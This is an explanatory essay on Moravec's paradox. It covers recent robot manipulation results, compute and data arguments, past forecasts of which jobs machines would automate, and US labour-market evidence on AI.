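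Safer driving does not prove that the cars match every human driving skill. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and Waymo's cars carry laser and radar sensors, keep to areas the company has chosen, and can get advice from remote staff. The cars do cope with cyclists and pedestrians in traffic, which was far beyond the Stanford Cart. But driving requires avoiding contact with objects, and the car's computer controls little more than steering and speed.

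### From camera image to movement

Many developers now use vision-language-action models for handling objects. These are robot policies (programs that turn sensor readings into movements) built on models already trained on images and text. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares Google's July 2023 model RT-2 to the early language model GPT-3 in its importance for the field.

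Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a typical design. They adapted π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, to a simulated two-armed robot on wheels. It works as follows:

1. Cameras on the head and both wrists each take a picture. A vision network divides each picture into 256 patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers.
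2. A language model with about two billion weights processes these lists together with the positions of the joints and the task. Most such models read a written instruction, but Larchenko and colleagues used a learned code for each of their 100 tasks.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts with 30 random movements and refines them in 20 rounds, using the language model's internal results. Each movement consists of 21 numbers, which control the wheels, torso, arms and grippers.
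4. The robot carries out 26 of the movements at double speed, which takes under half a second. Then the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

The training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's next action, and training adjusts the weights until the model's movements resemble the operator's. Larchenko and colleagues trained on recordings from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated housework competition run from Stanford. The competition supplies 200 demonstrations of each task, for a total of 1,950 hours.

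The demonstrations contain almost no recoveries from mistakes, so many attempts end after a single failed grasp. Policies can also fail when a scene differs from the demonstrations. In seven of ten bacon-cooking trials, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any demonstration. The policy's score on this task fell to zero, from 0.757 out of 1 a year earlier, although it also failed the three trials without this change.

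A vision-language-action model may also fail to use what its language model learned from text. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 controlled a real robot and put a doll in a basket in all five trials. When the instruction instead asked for the thing a child sleeps with, it failed all five. Two other systems succeeded in at least 90% of trials that required such knowledge, so this weakness looks easier to fix than poor grasping.

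### Results in homes and on shared tests

In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three homes that were not in the model's training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink. In related tests, performance rose with the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test rooms.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results from 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

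The BEHAVIOR Challenge allows a fairer comparison between teams because they all attempt the same tasks. In 2025 the winner completed 12.4% of its attempts at 50 household tasks on the held-out test, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks and reduced the time limit from twice the average human operator's time to one and a half times. Second place went to He, Ye and colleagues, who completed 41.2% of 2,000 attempts, according to their paper *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

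This is fast progress, but the test was made easier by having no new tasks or unfamiliar categories of object, according to the 2025 winners' report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). Robots therefore still fail most attempts at chores for which they have 200 demonstrations. Results vary greatly between similar chores. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that its system cooked hot dogs in all ten attempts and bacon in two, and never made a pizza.

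Larchenko and colleagues reviewed failures on ten tasks in both years. The rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%, and failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half. Dexterity failures, mostly from picking up or placing objects inaccurately, did not decline. One reason may be that more attempts now get as far as a difficult grip.

Real robots have trouble with the same things. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems in 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts, and none completed tasks reliably. In a separate test, they gave each policy 100 demonstrations of every task, but no policy completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid. On a tabletop, the Shanghai team's policies completed 57.9% of 240 trials, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, after separate training for each of the 12 tasks.

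General-purpose language models can now compete with these specialised policies. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 tasks where their own policy was weak. The model first practised on other layouts of each task, with access to human demonstrations, and kept notes, but its weights did not change. During the test it wrote short programs that measured positions in the camera images and set targets for the gripper, while a conventional controller moved the joints. Its average score, which gives partial credit for each goal achieved, was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy.

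The simulation paused while Astra reasoned, so a typical attempt took about 17 times longer than real time. Astra also had difficulty with pouring and precise placement. The *Embodied First Exam* (2026) included 54 tasks in both standard and real-time versions, and Astra solved 23 of the standard versions and 17 of the real-time ones. Strong reasoning can evidently make up for some missing motor skill, especially when the simulation pauses for it.

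### Is computing power still the problem?

Moravec blamed the lag on slow computers. That explanation is now easy to test, because a neural network performs about two operations per weight for every item it processes. For the policy that Larchenko and colleagues describe, the items are mainly image patches and movements:

| Part | Calculation | Operations per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2 × 2 billion weights × 827 items | 3.3 × 10¹² |
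| Vision network | 2 × 0.4 billion weights × 792 items | 0.6 × 10¹² |
| Action expert | 2 × 0.3 billion weights × 36 items × 20 rounds | 0.4 × 10¹² |

The total is 4.3 × 10¹² operations, and the cycle repeats about 2.3 times a second:

4.3 × 10¹² × 2.3 ≈ 10¹³ operations per second

If one operation counts as one instruction, that is 10 million MIPS. It is a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, but 2,000 times what he expected a robot to need for simple chores. It is also close to the 8 million MIPS that Llama 3.1 405B needs to write text as fast as a fast reader can read it, although the computation claim would lead one to expect a large gap.

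The calculation shows only that such hardware can run today's policies. Nobody knows how much computation a robot would need to handle objects as well as a person does, and it can't be inferred from a policy that fails most of its chores. But a robot can now have far more computing power than Moravec thought chores required and still do them badly, so it must lack something other than computing power.

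### Data, touch and hardware

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robotics mainly lacks data. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. By comparison, the BEHAVIOR demonstrations would take 81 days to watch.

More data helps, but robots may not need to close the whole gap. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that success in new places improved steadily with the number of places and objects in the training data. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for about 90% success on two simple tasks. Films of people may also replace some of the teleoperation. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% came after it began paying people to film themselves doing chores. In *Figure's Billion-Dollar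 Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026), Koetsier puts the programme's cost at a billion dollars over a year.

Rodney Brooks made a different objection in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a video of a hand records none of what they detect. On this view, more video will not teach a robot how firmly to hold a textbook.

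The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots that have no sense of touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of chores, such as frying an egg, which he thought would require advances beyond vision and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no force sensors, did nearly all the chores within three months. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. However, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that the company had trained its model further for these challenges. Completing a chore also does not show that a robot does it as well as a person.

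Another result suggests that the robot's body does matter. A later model, π0.7, folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. According to The Decoder, experienced operators did about as well when they first used those arms. People rarely fail to fold a T-shirt with their own hands, so the operators' failures must have come from the arms, the remote controls, the loss of touch or a lack of practice. The same limits may hold back the model.

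But human operators completed every task in BEHAVIOR with the same simulated robot, so poor hardware cannot explain most of the failures. Real robots also have to work for long periods without serious mistakes. Moravec reported in 2000 that customers rejected robots that made a serious mistake after a month of flawless work, and would accept one only if it ran for six months between mistakes. A robot that packs 150 items an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails 12 times in an eight-hour day. To last six months of working days between failures, it could fail only about once in 150,000 items.

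Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, which shows that machines can become very reliable at a sensorimotor task, but the company needed 11 years to open its first public service. Robots that handle objects are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 a customer of Physical Intelligence praised the company's latest model for reducing fatigue among the customer's "remote intervention team", the people who step in when a robot needs help.

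## Predictions about automation, and whether the paradox can predict

If reasoning is easier to give to machines than sensorimotor skill, machines should replace accountants before they replace cleaners. Several people have made such forecasts, and four are now old enough to check, at least in part. Moravec published a timetable in 1991. The psychologist Steven Pinker named threatened and safe jobs in his 1994 book *The Language Instinct*. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) of the University of Oxford estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) revised the evolutionary explanation and used it to list the work machines would take over early or late.

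| Forecast | Rule | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots match an animal's skills once computers match its brain | Simple universal robots in 2000–2010, robots that reason like people in 2030–2040 | The computers came on time but the universal robots did not; models without bodies already reason well |
| Pinker, 1994 | Problems that people find easy are hard for machines | Stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole boards at risk; gardeners, receptionists and cooks safe for decades | Right so far about gardeners and cooks; language models can do part of a receptionist's job |
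| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Dexterity, creativity and social skill protect a job | 47% of US employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two | No mass replacement yet; AI is affecting graphic design and software, which they rated safe |
| Erdil, 2024 | Skills that are both old and valuable for survival resist automation | Mathematics, research, software and digital art early; mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late | Right about mathematics, only partly about research; robots still fail at most household chores |

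### Moravec's timetable and Pinker's list

Moravec thought that a computer a thousand times faster than those in the robots of 1991 would give a robot roughly the brain power of a reptile, enough to clean bathrooms, tune up a car and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He predicted that robots of the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment, and that those of the 2020s would rehearse a job in simulation before doing it. He placed reasoning last because reasoning programs needed tidy facts, such as whether a knife is on the counter, and he expected the robot's simulator to supply them.

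Robotics researchers had computers of the required speed by about 2000, so this was a fair test of his rule, and the rule failed. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) had already admitted that there were "still no mobile utility robots to help us around the house". He moved his predicted dates to 2005 for small vacuum robots and 2010 for multipurpose robots. The Roomba, a robot vacuum made by a company that Brooks had co-founded, went on sale in 2002. However, the early models bumped their way around a room without a map, whereas Moravec had wanted robots that perceived their surroundings.

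His predictions about methods were more accurate. He expected a robot of the 2020s to practise making beef Stroganoff in simulation until it stopped hitting its elbow on the cabinet. By 2021 engineers were training walking robots in a similar way, although the engineers, not the robots, built the simulations. He also forecast that ordinary reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" within 40 years. In mathematics, this seems to have come true about five years early, and the models reached that level without a robot to supply the facts.

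Pinker's easy problems included recognising a face, answering a question and lifting a pencil. In 1994 computers were bad at all of these, so a receptionist's job seemed as safe from automation as a cook's. Machines have since acquired these skills decades apart, although people find them all easy, and now recognise faces and answer questions much better than they handle objects.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 jobs

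Frey and Osborne expected three bottlenecks to limit automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They and a group of machine-learning researchers picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and marked each as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne described every occupation by nine ratings from a US Labor Department database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 marks from the ratings, then used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment.

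To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the occupations they had marked and tested it on the rest. Given one job they had marked automatable and one they had not, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This suggests that their opinions followed a consistent pattern, but the check can't show that those opinions were correct.

Perception and manipulation protected few jobs in the results. None of the nine ratings measures eyesight. Three ratings represent the whole bottleneck (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), and high-risk jobs had a higher average than low-risk jobs on each of them. For manual dexterity the averages were 36 and 22. Creativity and social skill did most of the protecting, and the ranking almost reverses Pinker's:

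| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 |
| Receptionists | 0.96 |
| Landscapers and groundskeepers | 0.95 |
| Financial analysts | 0.23 |
| Graphic designers | 0.08 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.04 |

The classifier even gave waiters 0.94, although the researchers had confidently marked that job as one machines could not take over.

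Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, so full employment in 2026 does not refute their 47% figure. Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge. It fits taxi drivers, who were given a 0.89 probability of automation, now that driverless taxis carry passengers. It fits the low-probability end of the table badly. Goldman Sachs finds that AI is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets* records that, ten years after the study, Frey still expected the three bottlenecks to hold "for the foreseeable future" unless there were major breakthroughs.

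The study also explains why a forecast about skills can fail as a forecast about jobs. Engineers often change the task so that the machine doesn't need the skill, so automation can go ahead while perception remains unsolved. Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that each robot could determine exactly where it was. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where the work varies much less than on a building site.

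### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor uses a different name, Polanyi's paradox, for what makes such work hard to automate. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Autor uses the term to mean that engineers cannot program a computer to do a task if nobody can state the rules for it.

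This covers more than Moravec's paradox does, since Autor's examples include writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis as well as breaking an egg over a mixing bowl. It also offers an explanation, which is that people invented logic and arithmetic as sets of rules, so programmers already had the rules, but nobody ever had to write down how to walk. Minsky made a very similar point, that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Neither idea depends on how efficient evolution has made the brain.

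The two paradoxes also lead to different forecasts. A simple reading of Moravec's paradox implies that automation threatens managers more than janitors. Polanyi's paradox implies that both are safe and that automation threatens bookkeepers and assembly-line workers, whose tasks follow explicit procedures. Employment up to 2012 fits Autor's argument from Polanyi's paradox better. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while professional jobs and jobs in cleaning, food service and care grew strongly. Autor acknowledges that trade, weaker unions and other forces also shaped these trends.

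Machine learning has since weakened the constraint, as Autor thought it might, because a network can be trained on recorded examples of people using a skill, without stated rules. There is an enormous amount of persuasive writing to train on, but almost no data on how hard people's fingers press when they hold an egg.

### Erdil's revision of the evolutionary explanation

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, kept Moravec's idea that evolution explains the pattern but changed how it does so. He began with how much information the genome can hold. A position in the genome has four possible values, which takes two bits:

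3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 MB

Erdil gives 400 MB, roughly what one bit per pair would produce. The correction does not affect his argument. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 million MB, more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity. Evolution therefore cannot have stored the brain's connections one by one. In Erdil's view, it shaped the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person learns the rest.

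The comparison rules out a genome that specifies all of the brain's wiring, but the genome could still encode a few skills. The 60 million weights of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, take up 240 MB at four bytes each, about a third of the genome's capacity. Some of that capacity is needed to build the body, but a foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. Evolution may have supplied more of the skill itself than Erdil allows.

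Erdil then asks what gives people their advantage. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Over the roughly one billion seconds before age 30, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Leading AI models also learn from far more data than any person does. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the things people still do better.

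He expects to find the best of these algorithms in skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Basic communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. General reasoning is valuable but too recent.

Erdil concedes a gap here. Extra time helps evolution only if a better design exists, and he infers that one does because AI systems still perform poorly at some of these tasks, which is the fact he set out to explain. Moravec's argument that the brain is inefficient at reasoning had the same weakness.

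The revision also offers a way to predict which work will be automated next. Erdil argues that people should differ little in skills that evolution has heavily refined. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as the average, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the median, so they consider chess harder than language and language harder than muscle control. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. A wide gap between the median and the best performers, after equal training, would then suggest that a task will be automated early.

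He offers this as one signal among many, and it can conflict with his other rule. Violinists with equal training differ enormously in skill, which suggests that violin playing will be automated early, but it also requires the hand control that he expects to be hard to automate.

Erdil's list of early candidates was the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, then software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management. He did not treat all in-person work as safe, because teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity, while mechanics, plumbers and surgeons need a lot. After two years the list looks good, most clearly in mathematics, where a model has settled the invariant subspace problem. It looks weakest on AI research, where models failed Epoch AI's own test of inventing a training method. But the forecast was not very daring. OpenAI had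 announced o3, a model with record scores in mathematics and programming, a week earlier, and anyone extending current trends would have written a similar list.

Erdil also expected machines to do better where they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. This has nothing to do with evolution, and it may account for most of the success of his predictions. Mathematics and software are recent skills with plentiful data or answers that a program can check, while handling objects is an old skill with little data, so both explanations fit these cases. Object recognition is a better test. It is old and valuable for survival, but machines became good at it with labelled photographs and faster processors, so the availability of data was a better predictor than evolutionary age.

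### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. To test it, someone would have to take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI.

He thinks the pattern would vanish if researchers included two large groups of tasks that they ignore. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and machines, so nobody discusses them. Predicting hit songs and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, so few serious researchers try. That leaves tasks such as football, which is easy for people but hard for machines, and searching the web, which machines do far better than people. Anyone who looks only at these will see a strong negative relationship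 between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines.

This is a good argument against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and against Pinker's slogan, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Moravec's original claim was narrower, comparing formal reasoning with perception and mobility, and he did not discuss hit songs. In 1991 he described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, while roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. Leaving out other tasks can't create that gap, and Narayanan himself accepts that moving the pieces was the harder part.

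One of his examples is also doubtful. He lists NP-complete problems among those that will probably always be hard for AI. No known method solves every large case of these problems quickly, but computers still find excellent delivery routes through thousands of stops, which no person could do by hand.

Narayanan calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious", and the evidence from vision and robots gives him a good deal of support. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not exist as a separate skill, because human reasoning rests on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. Language models are evidence against this idea, unless they absorbed that older knowledge from text.

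Narayanan's most useful point is that reasoning was never easy for AI in general. The symbolic programs that impressed Moravec worked only in narrow domains with fixed rules. Narayanan suspects that open-ended reasoning is now limited by a shortage of real-world knowledge and of ways to check answers. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

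Results later in 2026 support this diagnosis better than his wider view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Specialists had failed for decades to find the invariant subspace proof, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that models can now work out unfamiliar rules and goals. But in both cases, a proof checker or the game's own program could confirm success. The models did poorly where results were hard to judge, as in Epoch AI's research test.

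Narayanan also blames the paradox for bad decisions. If people believe reasoning is easy for machines, they expect AI to run companies and governments soon, and some want to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. If they believe robotics is hard, they take what he calls false comfort and stop preparing for it. As a precedent for sudden progress, he cites the jump in object recognition around 2012, which relied largely on scientific ideas that existed before Moravec published *Mind Children*.

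He recommends adapting to existing technologies instead of predicting new ones, because adoption is slow. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. This is in tension with his warning about robots, because if adoption takes decades, people would still have time to respond to a sudden breakthrough in robotics. They would have less time to train for a different career, though, and for that they need at least a rough forecast.

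### What the jobs figures can show

Recent American figures seem at first to fit the order of automation that Moravec's paradox suggests, with office work shrinking and manual work growing. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

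According to the researchers, these workers are missing mostly because companies never hired them, not because of layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. That difference suggests AI may have contributed, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the shortfall. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

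*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because the layoffs are announcements since May 2023 for which companies chose the explanation themselves, while the construction figure is an estimate of growth since 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). The construction jobs exist because AI companies want more buildings, so they don't show that robots can't build. They would be evidence about the paradox only if somebody had offered the builders a capable robot.

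Autor's work suggests that machines that take over part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable, as excavators did for construction workers who learned to drive them. Employment is therefore not a direct measure of what machines can do, and it can hold steady even when they can do a lot. In November, Goldman's economists wrote that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to appear and that they expected larger effects after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

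Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, come closer to isolating a cause in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They sorted 321 occupations by exposure to AI, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, then compared changes in pay and employment between the more and less exposed occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7%, with no detectable effect on employment. The method cannot rule out another shock to the same occupations at the same time. If AI was the cause, Pinker's stock analysts should have suffered most, but top earners showed no significant effect, and service workers had the largest fall, 24.3%.
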